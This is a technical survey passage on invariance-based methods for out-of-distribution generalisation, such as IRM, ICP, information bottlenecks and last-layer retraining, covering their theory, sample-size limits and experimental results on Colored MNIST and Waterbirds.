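Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a condition under which an invariant feature has the best worst-case performance, even in nonlinear problems. For every possible environment, there must be a modified version, also possible, in which the rest of the input gives no information about Y beyond what the feature gives. They illustrate it with a photograph of a dog on grass. A studio could reproduce the same wind and light in front of a green screen, and then only the dog's appearance would help to identify the animal. If every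 future photograph will show an animal in its natural habitat, the condition fails and a good predictor should use the background.

X₁ comes close to meeting this condition, because X₂ is almost always zero when θ is near 1/3 and then adds no information. To find such a feature by maximising its information about Y, Koyama and Yamaguchi also require one invariant feature of which all the others are functions. X₁ and X₂ violate this requirement because neither is a function of the other, so the feature that is more informative in training can be the wrong choice.

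### Overlapping supports in classification

In linear regression, the slope seen over one range of feature values also applies outside it. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that classification is harder, even with linear features. If the cows and camels in the training data form two groups with a gap between them, many boundaries fit through the gap, and test animals may fall where those boundaries disagree. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee the right answer for those animals, so Ahuja and colleagues assume that the support of the invariant features (the set of values they can take) includes no new values at test, although how often each value occurs can still change.

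ERM and IRM can fail even then, if the spurious features take new values. Suppose the shape S is 0 or 1 and completely determines the label. The background B is 0 or 1 and agrees with S at a rate above 50% that varies between environments. A model could learn the rule that outputs 1 when S + 0.9B is at least 0.95. This rule classifies all four combinations of S and B correctly, so no final predictor can improve on it in any environment. It therefore satisfies IRM's constraint when the loss counts errors, and even infinitely many such training environments would not rule it out. But it wrongly outputs 1 if S = 0 and B = 2, and wrongly outputs 0 if S = 1 and B = −1.

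Once S is known, B doesn't help predict the label, so {S, B} is an invariant set, like soil moisture and rainfall in the crop example. The original Colored MNIST is different because some of its labels are flipped, so colour still helps predict the label once the digit is known. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people resemble the first case, since the labeller looks at the animal and not the grass.

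*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* supports the view that IRM has no advantage in such cases.

 

That 2020 paper proves that when only the distribution of the inputs changes, ERM and IRM both come close to the best predictor, given enough data and a model class that contains that predictor.

### The information bottleneck

To fix this, Ahuja and colleagues choose the predictor whose output has the lowest entropy among the accurate predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to describe a variable. If the background agrees with the shape 90% of the time, the shape alone has an entropy of 1 bit and the two together have 1.47 bits. The background alone also has 1 bit, but it gives the wrong label 10% of the time. The shape is therefore the lowest-entropy representation that makes no errors.

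This idea, known as the information bottleneck, provably works when the shape determines the label up to random flips, the invariant features take no new values, and each spurious feature is a linear function of the invariant ones plus its own noise. Any weight on a spurious feature would add that noise to the output and raise the output's entropy. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues add a penalty on the output's variance, which is easier to compute than entropy, to the ERM or IRMv1 objective.

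| Test accuracy | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cows and camels, 3 environments | 58% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated cows and camels, 6 environments | 63% | 54% | 98% | 57% |
| Coloured digits, shape fully informative | 60% | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Original Colored MNIST | 17% | 67% | 50% | 68% |

The bottleneck helps most where the theory predicts it will, and the invariance penalty is still needed on the original Colored MNIST. The combined method should be the safe choice when nobody knows which case applies, but it did little better than guessing on the cows and camels task with six environments.

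The bottleneck can also fail when the spurious feature is simpler than the invariant one. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives an example in which the invariant feature is −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, and its sign determines the label. The spurious feature is 1 or −1 in one training environment and 0.5 or −0.5 in the other, and its sign always matches the label. Both features allow perfect training accuracy, but the spurious one has an entropy of 1 bit and the invariant one has 2.58 bits. The bottleneck therefore selects the spurious feature, and the classifier's error is 100% when that feature's sign reverses at test time. Similarly, a plain green background could be easier to describe than a cow.

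Deng and Jia's method avoids this failure and does not need the invariant features to have overlapping supports. It works even with a single environment, but it requires answers to counterfactual questions as well as ordinary data.

### Recovering the hidden features first

Ahuja and colleagues suggest splitting a nonlinear problem in two: first recover the hidden features from the input, then apply a linear method to them. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, take a related approach with a method called iCaRL, which has three phases:

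1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that models how hidden features generate the input, using the label and the environment as extra information.
2. Test pairs of recovered features to find the causes of Y. Two causes become more dependent once Y is known. If a field has a high yield despite little rain, for example, it probably had plenty of fertiliser.
3. Train an ordinary predictor on the causes. For a new input, search for the hidden features that best reproduce it, and predict from those.

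The first phase relies on an identifiability theorem, which gives the conditions under which the data determine the hidden features up to their order and a simple transformation of each. The features must generate the input in the same way in every environment, without losing information apart from added noise. Their distribution given the label and environment must belong to the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian, and there can be no hidden common causes.

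The label and environment must also change the features' distribution in enough different ways. Each feature needs at least two parameters, so ten features require at least 21 distinct combinations of label and environment. With two labels, that takes at least 11 environments. A label with many values could reduce the number of environments needed, possibly to one. The model behind the ball example fails this condition however many environments there are, because the variance of its invariant features never changes.

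Lu and colleagues prove that iCaRL has the best possible worst-case performance under these assumptions and with unlimited data. The assumed distribution gives every value of the causes some probability in every environment, which rules out the support problem, but a finite sample will still leave large regions empty.

Lu and colleagues tested iCaRL on a chain in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. A random neural network turned X₁ and X₂ into ten observed numbers. The noise in X₂ had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 at test. The mean squared error at test was 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for iCaRL. Replacing the identifiable autoencoder with a standard one raised iCaRL's error to 1,175, so the first phase clearly matters. iCaRL had the lowest error of the methods compared, but it still did far worse than always predicting zero, which would have had an error of about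 1 because Y had a variance of only 1.

Nonlinearity is less of an obstacle when the candidate causes are observed. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) assumes that each cause has its own nonlinear effect on Y and that these effects add up. It approximates each effect by a weighted sum of fixed curves, so the search for causes becomes a linear problem again. In simulations with five environments and six variables, two of them causes, its method found the exact set of causes substantially more often than a nonlinear version of ICP, and in less time.

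## Small samples and estimation error

Most of the failures described so far would happen even with unlimited data. But real samples are finite, so a relationship that is identical in two environments will look slightly different in two datasets. A method that requires exact invariance can reject the right predictor along with the wrong ones.

### Exact constraints on inexact data

Kamath and colleagues show this with the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, where the digit does not match the label with probability α and the colour does not match it with probability β. They start with three training environments that share α = 0.25, then change all the values slightly to imitate sampling error.

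| Environment | Exact α and β | Perturbed α and β | Best multiple of the digit bit, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 and 0.1 | 0.245 and 0.105 | 0.510 |
| Second | 0.25 and 0.2 | 0.255 and 0.195 | 0.490 |
| Third | 0.25 and 0.3 | 0.251 and 0.302 | 0.498 |

With the exact values, full IRM and linear IRM both return the right predictor, 0.5 times the digit bit. With the perturbed values, linear IRM returns the predictor that is always zero.

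The best multiple of the digit bit, 1 − 2α, was 0.5 in all three environments. After the perturbation it differs between them, so no single predictor based on the digit is optimal everywhere. A symmetric predictor that also uses colour has only two values to adjust, a and b from the earlier derivation, but it must satisfy one equation per environment. Three equations in two unknowns rarely have a common solution other than zero. The zero predictor always passes because rescaling zero changes nothing.

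Full IRM is even more fragile. A constant prediction satisfies its constraint only if the average label is the same in every environment. In real samples, the proportions of the two labels will also differ slightly between environments, so no predictor satisfies the constraint.

The perturbations are realistic. The standard error of α estimated from n examples is √(0.25 × 0.75/n), which is 0.005 when n is 7,500.

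IRMv1 only penalises violations of invariance, so its solution can still contain small ones. In the exact environments, raising the penalty weight λ moves the solution from the ERM predictor, which relies mostly on colour, to the digit-only predictor. In the perturbed environments, the solution changes in almost the same way at first, but it switches abruptly to zero when λ is large enough.

The switch happens because the right predictor now has a small penalty. Half the digit bit has a total loss of 1.126 and a total penalty of about 0.00005, while the zero predictor has a loss of 1.5 and no penalty. Zero therefore scores better once λ exceeds about 7,300. (Small adjustments to the predictor can lower its penalty further, so the actual switch comes somewhat later.)

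With more data, the sampling error in each slope shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the penalty it creates shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The λ above which zero minimises the objective therefore grows in proportion to n. Raising λ without limit on a fixed dataset leads to the useless predictor, but if λ stays fixed while the data grow, the predictor still relies partly on colour. Kamath and colleagues suggest raising λ with the sample size but do not specify the rate. In this example, any λ that grows without limit but more slowly than n should work, such as one proportional to √n.

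They also suggest relaxing full IRM itself by letting the final predictor's loss be up to ε above the best possible in each environment. They leave open how to implement this.

### How much data a relaxed constraint needs

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* analyses a relaxed form of linear IRM that picks the predictor with the lowest training loss among those whose squared slope, averaged over the environments, is at most ε. The tolerance ε allows for sampling error.

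Squaring the average slope in a sample overestimates the true squared slope on average, because the sample average is noisy. For half the digit bit, the true slope is zero when α = 0.25, but the squared slope in a sample of 7,500 averages 0.000025. The paper avoids this bias by pairing the examples within each environment, multiplying the two slopes in each pair and averaging the products. This estimate is correct on average, and standard inequalities apply to it because it is an ordinary mean. But it is much noisier, with a typical error of about 0.003 in the same example.

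The paper proves that the following numbers of examples are enough. H is the number of candidate predictors, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and L and L′ are the largest possible loss and slope on one example. The training loss may exceed the best possible by up to ν.

| What changes between environments | Examples for ERM | Examples for IRM with slack ε |
|---|---|---|
| Only the distribution of the inputs | (8L²/ν²) log(2H/δ) | The larger of (8L²/ν²) log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2/δ) |
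| A spurious feature's relation to the label | (8L²/ν²) log(2H/δ) | (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2H/δ) |

In the first row, the two methods need almost the same amount of data when H is large. In the second row, ERM needs no more data than in the first, but it approaches a predictor that uses the spurious feature, while IRM approaches the invariant predictor.

In the linear version of the second case, the squared distance between IRM's weights and the ideal weights is at most ε, so the distance is at most √ε. Halving this limit on the distance means dividing ε by 4, which multiplies 1/ε², and therefore the bound on the number of examples, by 16. For example, with L′ = 1, a thousand candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 1.7 million examples for a distance of 0.1 and 27 million for 0.05.

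These are upper bounds, and far fewer examples may be enough. The factor of 16 is probably too pessimistic, because the paper's analysis of ERM under covariate shift gives the same factor, while ordinary linear regression needs only about 4 times the data to halve its error. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best possible factor is also 4 in their linear Gaussian model if the environments are varied enough, but the method that achieves it may take exponential time.

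They also prove that no method reliably finds the invariant features when the sample is well below a critical size. If k of d dimensions are invariant, this size grows in proportion to k(d − k). Finding 4 invariant dimensions among 100 therefore takes six times as much data as finding 4 among 20, if the environments are equally informative.

More examples are not enough without more environments. The number of environments that the bound for IRM requires grows in proportion to the number of inputs in linear models, and to the number of inputs raised to the power p if Y is a polynomial of degree p in the causes. With 10 inputs and a cubic relationship, that is on the order of a thousand environments. The theorem also has to exclude candidates with weights close to zero, because the zero predictor satisfies the constraint at any slack. It therefore assumes that the collapse Kamath and colleagues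 found does not occur.

### Four versions of Colored MNIST

To test the theory, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares the methods on four versions of Colored MNIST:

- Covariate shift: no labels are wrong, but the dataset keeps more of the images whose colour matches the label. Colour adds no information about the label once the digit is known.
- Effect of the label: this is the original version, where the final label determines the colour, with some exceptions.
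- Confounding: the colour depends on whether the image's label was flipped. Digit and colour together therefore predict the label well in training.
- Hybrid: each image follows the original rule with probability 0.8 and the confounded rule otherwise.

In each version, the relationship between colour and label reverses at test time. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method got wrong, averaged over ten runs.

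| Training examples | Covariate shift: ERM / IRM | Effect of the label: ERM / IRM | Confounding: ERM / IRM | Hybrid: ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3 / 42.8 | 78.0 / 77.1 | 65.2 / 65.6 | 65.4 / 67.0 |
| 5,000 | 23.9 / 28.9 | 75.2 / 74.9 | 67.9 / 67.6 | 62.9 / 61.1 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 / 14.8 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 62.1 / 51.5 |
| 30,000 | 9.9 / 11.2 | 69.9 / 49.6 | 67.3 / 47.0 | 60.5 / 35.0 |
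| 60,000 | 8.2 / 9.6 | 72.0 / 32.8 | 67.6 / 44.9 | 59.7 / 32.8 |

Under covariate shift, neither ERM nor IRM is clearly better, and both improve steadily with more data. In the other three versions, more data hardly improves ERM but greatly reduces IRM's error. However, IRM has almost no advantage with 5,000 examples or fewer, so someone who tried it only on a small dataset would conclude that it doesn't work.

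IRM's final result under confounding is also weak, since random guessing would get 50% wrong. The paper suggests that the confounded version may need more data than the original.

Regression experiments with ten inputs gave more mixed results. Under covariate shift, ERM's squared distance from the ideal weights fell from 0.18 with 200 examples to 0.018 with 2,000. This tenfold drop matches the usual 1/√n rate for the unsquared distance and is much faster than the bound guarantees. When some of the inputs were effects of Y, IRM's squared distance fell only from 0.63 to 0.54. This was still below ERM's 0.77, but IRM had stopped improving. More data alone probably would not have helped, because there were only two environments, far fewer than the theorem requires, and the largest penalty weight tried was 0.1.

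IRM's advantage can also shrink with more training data. On another version of Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues found that test accuracy with 500 training images was 72% for IRM and 69% for ERM. With 2,000 images, it was 91% for IRM and 90% for ERM. A network trained on greyscale images reached 93%, so few of the labels can have been wrong. Shape was therefore a good predictor, and ERM could also learn to use it given enough images.

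### When a test rejects the true causes

ICP allows for sampling error by using a statistical test, but its guarantee holds only if the test rejects the true parents no more often than the significance level, such as 5%. Patel checked whether several tests for nonlinear relationships meet this requirement, using simulated data with ten variables, five environments and 2,000 observations.

The table gives rejection rates. Rejecting the parents is always an error, but the test should reject the sets in the last two columns because they are not invariant.

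| Test design | Parents, linear mechanism | Parents, saturating mechanism | Some parents missing | Parents plus an effect of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group by predicted value | 0.493 | 0.240 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flexible regression, no grouping | 0.060 | 0.160 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Flexible regression, group by inputs | 0.067 | 0.087 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

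Of the first two designs, both natural choices, one rejects the true parents about half the time and the other always rejects them, even when the mechanism is linear. This happens because interventions move the parents to different ranges in different environments.

The first design fits one regression to all the data, groups observations with similar predictions, and compares the errors across environments within each group. But similar predictions can come from different inputs. If Y depends on A + B, then A = 3 and B = 0 gives the same prediction as A = 0 and B = 3. Suppose the first combination is common in one environment and the second in another. If the fitted regression is slightly too high for one combination and too low for the other, the errors will differ between the environments even though the mechanism for Y is the same in both.

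The generalised covariance measure uses two regressions. One predicts Y from the candidate variables, and the other predicts which environment an observation came from. The test checks whether their errors are correlated. When the environments barely overlap, the environment can be predicted almost perfectly from the candidate variables, and the second regression becomes unreliable. Patel blames this lack of overlap rather than the regression settings. But much weaker regularisation (the constraint that keeps a regression's weights small) cut the false-rejection rate from 1.000 to 0.133, so the settings must also have mattered a lot.

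Patel's preferred design, in the last row, fits a more flexible regression and groups observations with similar inputs. It then shuffles the environment labels within each group to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Its false-rejection rates are close to 0.05, but it detects an added effect of Y only 28% of the time. A test needs observations with similar inputs from different environments, and the strong interventions that make invariance informative also make such observations scarce.

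A false rejection of the parents can make ICP's output wrong or empty. In the variant of the first regression example where only the variance of the cause X₁ changes, {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} are both invariant. If the test wrongly rejects {X₁} but accepts {X₁, X₂}, ICP returns the effect X₂ as a cause. If it rejects both, ICP returns nothing. With a false-rejection rate of 0.493, the guaranteed probability that ICP returns only causes falls from 95% to about 51%.

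In Patel's simulations with 1,000 variables and four parents, the intersection of the accepted sets contained a total of three false causes over eight runs when there were 1,000 observations, and none when there were 2,000.

### Sets that are almost invariant

The opposite mistake is to accept a set that is not invariant. If ICP accepts {X₂} in the same variant, it identifies no causes. With 500 observations per environment, a test at the 0.05 level would detect the small change in the coefficient on X₂ (from 0.952 to 0.968) only about 24% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,500 observations per environment.

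No sample size is enough to detect every possible difference between environments, because the difference could always be smaller. Patel's theorem on recovering the parents therefore assumes that, for every candidate set of variables that is not invariant, the distribution of Y given that set varies across environments by more than a fixed margin. With two environments, the margin must be more than about 47 times the squared estimation error, and with five environments about 209 times. These conditions are sufficient, so the test may work with a smaller margin.

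In the best case, halving the margin doubles the data required. The increase is larger when the conditional distributions are hard to estimate, as they usually are without a simple model for Y. For example, if the estimation error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/4), halving the margin quadruples the data required.

The n in this theorem is the size of the smallest environment, because the smaller sample limits how accurately two environments can be compared. In the example with X₂, if the first environment has 500 observations, unlimited data from the second would raise the chance of noticing the difference from 24% to only 36%. A study with 100,000 patients from one hospital and 200 from another is therefore much less informative than its total size suggests.

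Testing more sets also creates more chances for error. Patel's procedure first narrows the 1,000 variables to ten, then considers the 385 sets of up to four. Even a 1% error rate per set would produce about four mistakes on average. With 500 observations, the test accepted 25 of the 210 four-variable sets on average, and the intersection was empty. With 2,000 observations, it accepted four.

The scores below use the same measure of overlap as Patel's experiment on parent activation, where 1 is perfect.

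| Observations | Intersection, nonlinear test | ICP, linear test |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The linear test did better at every sample size, although the true relationships were nonlinear. A simpler model can do better even when it is slightly wrong, because it has less to estimate. A linear version of IRMv1 scored zero throughout.

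### Using a few examples from the new environment

When ICP returns nothing because too many sets passed, those sets may still be useful for prediction. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that at least one of them remains invariant in a new environment if the equation for Y does not change there. A few labelled examples from the new environment can then help to choose among the sets. For instance, a model for skin cancer could use only the causes of the disease, or also a symptom whose relation to the disease may differ in the new group of patients.

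Their method, for linear regression, trains one predictor per set on the plentiful old data and then uses the new examples in three steps:

1. Train another predictor on the new examples alone, and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from it. If none remain, use this new predictor.
2. Combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that fits the new examples well, and discard any candidate too far from the average.
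3. Repeat the second step until it discards nothing more or would discard every candidate.

The first step protects against a set that is badly wrong in the new environment. Whether the method can match the best candidate also depends on the gap in error between that candidate and the others. With M candidates and n new examples, a gap of roughly log(M)/n is enough if there is plenty of old data and the inputs have not shifted too far. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples can require a gap of about √(log(M)/n). For 32 candidates and 100 new examples, these gaps are about 0.03 and 0.19, ignoring constants.

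Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. If the gap is too small for the number of new examples, even unlimited old data is not enough to reliably identify the better of two candidates. In linear causal models, large changes between the old and new environments create large gaps, so knowing which sets might be invariant helps most when the new environment is very different.

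## Networks that fit every training example

A large neural network can often fit every training example, including mislabelled ones. This is called interpolation, and it can make the invariance penalty ineffective, so that a wrong predictor looks perfectly invariant. Sampling error can have the opposite effect, making the right predictor look slightly non-invariant.

### How the penalty vanishes

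With squared error, each example adds (prediction − label) × prediction to the slope that IRMv1 penalises. This term is zero when the prediction equals the label. A network that has memorised all its training images therefore has no penalty in any environment, even if it relies heavily on colour. Unlike in the two-bit problem, errors don't have to cancel for this to happen, because every error is zero.

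*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proves that exact IRM has the same weakness. No final predictor can improve on a model with zero training loss in every environment, so such a model solves the IRM problem whatever features it uses. REx fails too, because losses that are all zero have no variance to penalize. Adding environments does not help as long as the network can fit them all.

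The logistic loss never reaches zero, but the penalty still becomes negligible. The margin m is the label (1 or −1) times the model's output, so a large margin means a confident correct answer. The slope for one example is −m/(1 + eᵐ), which is about −0.00045 at a margin of 10. If every example in an environment has that margin, the penalty adds only about 0.002 to the loss, even with a weight λ of 10,000. Multiplying all the outputs by 1.2 would cut this to about 0.00005 without changing how much the network relies on any feature. Training can therefore lower the penalty just by making the network more confident.

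Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a related result for linear models that can separate the training data perfectly. With the logistic loss and a penalty on large weights, IRMv1 and ERM both approach the classifier with the largest possible margin as that penalty shrinks towards zero. The invariance penalty therefore makes no difference in the limit.

Lin and colleagues observed the penalty vanishing on Colored MNIST. They trained networks with ERM, measured the REx penalty without applying it, and measured how many test predictions were vulnerable to a change of colour. The penalty rose as the networks learned to use colour, then fell to zero as they memorised the training images, although 60% to 70% of the predictions still depended on colour. It vanished sooner in wider networks and with fewer images. When training did apply the IRMv1 or REx penalty, the penalty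 again fell to zero, but only 20% to 40% of predictions still depended on colour, so the penalties had apparently reduced the reliance on colour before they vanished.

### A theorem about every interpolating method

A better training method might find a predictor that is invariant and also fits all the data. Wald and colleagues show that this can be impossible even for linear classifiers. In their model, an input is a list of d numbers:

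x = Y(c + θs) + noise

The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, c is the core signal, and s is the spurious signal, at right angles to c. The noise is Gaussian. Only θ differs between environments. It is 1 in the first training environment, θ₂ in the second, and can take any value from −1 to 1 at test. An invariant classifier gives no weight to the direction s. With unlimited data, calibration, REx and several fairness criteria all reduce to this condition.

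The theorem measures how well a classifier fits by its normalised margin. This is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, divided by the typical length of the noise. Choose any positive margin γ up to 1/(4√N), where N is the total number of examples, and any target error. If each environment has more than 65 examples, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions d for which each of these statements holds with probability at least 99%:

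- A simple average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier that fits all the training data with a margin above 1/(4√N).
- A two-stage algorithm, described below, finds a classifier whose error is below the target for every θ.
- If the directions of c and s are random, any classifier learned from the data with a margin above γ has an error of at least 50% for some θ.

In this setting, a classifier with weights proportional to c is invariant and fits all the training data if the target error is small enough. But many other classifiers fit the data equally well, and no method can reliably pick out the invariant one.

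The case θ₂ = 0.5 shows why. Multiplying each example by its label and averaging within each environment gives c + s and c + 0.5s, plus noise. Twice the second average minus the first is c plus noise. The spurious signal cancels, so using the result as weights gives an almost invariant classifier.

When d is very large, the noise in one example is nearly at right angles to the noise in any other, so it overlaps only with itself. The training examples from the first environment entered the weights with a minus sign, so this overlap pushes each of them toward the wrong label. In the theorem's setting it outweighs the core signal, and the classifier mislabels these examples even though it correctly labels new ones from the same environment. To fit every training example, a classifier has to give each one a positive weight, and then the spurious signals add up instead of cancelling.

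The proof first uses the fact that N examples span only N of the d dimensions and give the learner almost no information about c and s outside that span. Weights outside the span therefore barely affect how the classifier uses either signal, so the proof can treat the classifier as a weighted sum of training examples. The proof then finds the smallest total weight that the first environment's examples can have if the classifier achieves a margin of γ. If s is strong enough relative to c, this weight makes the classifier respond to s at least as strongly as to c. For some θ between −1 and 0, s then cancels the core signal, and the classifier does no better than guessing.

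Positive weights can remove the spurious signal if θ₂ is clearly negative. For example, with θ values of 1 and −1 and equally large environments, the unweighted average of all the data cancels s. The theorem therefore excludes most such cases. For environments of equal size, it requires θ₂ to be above about −0.01, even at the largest γ allowed. It covers every θ₂ only if the first environment has at least about 4,600 times as many examples as the second. These constants are probably loose, but environments in which the spurious correlation reverses are easier for interpolating methods.

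The signal strengths and the number of dimensions in the theorem are also chosen after γ is fixed, and that number must grow at least as fast as N². The theorem rules out a general guarantee for interpolating methods but does not prove that every large network relies on spurious features.

### The two-stage algorithm and its tests

The algorithm that succeeds in this model applies the invariance condition only after most of the fitting is over:

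1. Split the data from each environment in half. Use the first half to compute one classifier per environment, the average of the examples multiplied by their labels.
2. Use the second half to choose how to combine the two classifiers. The combination must have the same average output in both environments for examples with Y = 1. Among the combinations that meet this condition, choose the one that best matches the labels.

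In the example above, the second stage finds roughly the same combination, which is the second average minus half the first. Because it fits only two numbers, it cannot satisfy the condition by memorising examples. The guarantee requires the two values of θ to differ by more than 0.1.

Wald and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with 800 examples from an environment with θ = 1 and 100 from one with θ = 0. The spurious signal was twice as strong as the core signal. They compared ERM, IRMv1, REx and three other methods over 15 random draws, increasing the number of dimensions. In low dimensions, the invariance methods had clearly better worst-case accuracy than ERM. As the dimensions increased, every method except the two-stage algorithm reached perfect training accuracy. The other invariance methods lost their advantage over ERM, and IRMv1 became almost identical to it. The two-stage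 algorithm, which used a REx penalty in its second stage, still learned robust classifiers.

They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A fixed, pretrained network turned each image into 512 features, and a random transformation converted these into a new set of 50 to 2,500 features. A logistic regression began to fit all 4,795 training images when it had about 1,000 of the new features.

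This test penalized differences between the two backgrounds in how often the classifier mistook a waterbird for a landbird, rather than using IRMv1. With ordinary one-stage training, the penalty narrowed this gap only when the classifier had fewer than 1,000 features. With two-stage training, it narrowed the gap by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features. Both stages used the whole training set, so the benefit did not depend on holding data back. The results suggest that other penalties computed on the training data have the same problem as IRM.

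### Attempts to keep the penalty active

Bayesian IRM, a method from Lin and colleagues, replaces the single final predictor with a probability distribution over final predictors. It estimates one distribution from the pooled data and another from each environment. The penalty measures how much better an environment's own distribution explains its data than the pooled one does. A range of plausible predictors is less likely than a single predictor to fit a small dataset perfectly by luck.

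The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST for a network with 390 units per hidden layer. The last row is for ERM on data without the spurious colour.

| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 images | 10,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 21.0% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 58.7% | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| REx | 69.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% | 32.6% |
| Bayesian IRM | 70.0% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 60.0% |
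| ERM without colour | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

Bayesian IRM loses little accuracy when data are scarce, so much of IRMv1's decline must come from overfitting rather than from too little information in the sample. With 10,000 images, widening the hidden layers from 64 to 1,024 units also lowered REx's accuracy from 55.2% to 32.4%, but Bayesian IRM's only from 67.4% to 63.5%. More ordinary precautions against overfitting helped less. Combining early stopping with ten times the usual weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised IRMv1's accuracy from 35.6% to 50.7%.

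*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) limits the number of connections the network can use during training. In the paper's linear analysis, a model with more features than training examples can reach zero loss and zero penalty by using all its features. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, it can do this even without the invariant features. A model limited to a few features cannot fit the data this way and has to rely on the most useful ones.

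With 50,000 Colored MNIST images, IRMv1's accuracy peaked at 68.5% with 160 hidden units and fell to 60.2% with 640. Sparse IRM's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.6% over the same range. ERM with the same sparsity restriction reached only 23.5% with 640 units, so sparsity alone was not enough. Zhou and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the colour from each model's features. It was right 89% of the time for IRMv1 and 50% for Sparse IRM, which is no better than guessing.

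Both methods also improved a larger network, ResNet-18, on images that join a photograph to a misleading handwritten digit. IRMv1 scored 51.3%, Bayesian IRM 59.3% and Sparse IRM 63.9%. ERM scored 83.7% on a version without the misleading digit, so each method closed less than half of the gap between IRMv1 and that score.

In *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, Du and Banerjee (2025) found errors in the proof of how much data Sparse IRM needs. In their corrected analysis, the amount of data needed grows polynomially with the number of invariant features and only logarithmically with the total number of features. They also propose a simpler method that restricts only the last layer, setting all but its largest weights to zero after each training step. On a similar task with photographs and digits, it scored 62.4%, against 57.3% for Sparse IRM and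 52.9% for IRMv1. It added 4% to ERM's training time, compared with 23% for Sparse IRM.

The theory does not fully explain these gains. The sparse methods in that comparison removed only 12% of the removable weights, which leaves a large network with plenty of capacity to memorise. On a ten-colour version of Colored MNIST, Du and Banerjee report training accuracies of 92% for Sparse IRM, 81% for their own method and 71% for IRMv1. The sparse methods fitted more of the training data than IRMv1 but still had higher test accuracy, at 65% and 63% against 59%.

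### Good features and a bad last layer

All these methods try to stop the network from learning the wrong features. But an ordinary network may already have the right ones and give them too little weight in its last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this on Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

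A network trained with ERM on images in which 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. Replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey raised this to 93.7%. The same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94% even for a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds. Both networks had clearly learned to recognise the birds, though pretraining on a large collection of photographs probably helped.

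Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the trained network, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. The table compares this with Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it performs worst.

| Task and spurious feature | ERM | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
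| Hair colour in portraits: gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Contradictions between sentences: negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments: mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The gain came with a drop in average accuracy on Waterbirds, from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps classify most of the images. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that fitting the new layer to held-out images worked much better than reusing the training images. This is consistent with the analysis of interpolation, since a network's features can make memorised images look easier to classify than new ones.

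The method needs examples in which the spurious correlation is absent, so someone has to know what the spurious feature is, whereas IRM needs only environment labels. The network may also not have learned the right features. In a test on pairs of joined images, a simple digit that always matched the label in training stopped the network from learning to distinguish cars from trucks well. When the digit matched only 99% of the time, the network did learn the difference. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

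Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar view of ERM's features on standard image datasets with several environments. They trained a network with ERM on the training environments, froze its features, and fitted a new last layer using data from both the training and test environments. The test data would not normally be available, but using it measures how accurate a classifier built on these features could be. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points above the best existing methods and usually close to that of a whole network trained on all the environments. Refitting the last layer on features from before the ERM training did not work well, so the ERM training had produced the useful features.

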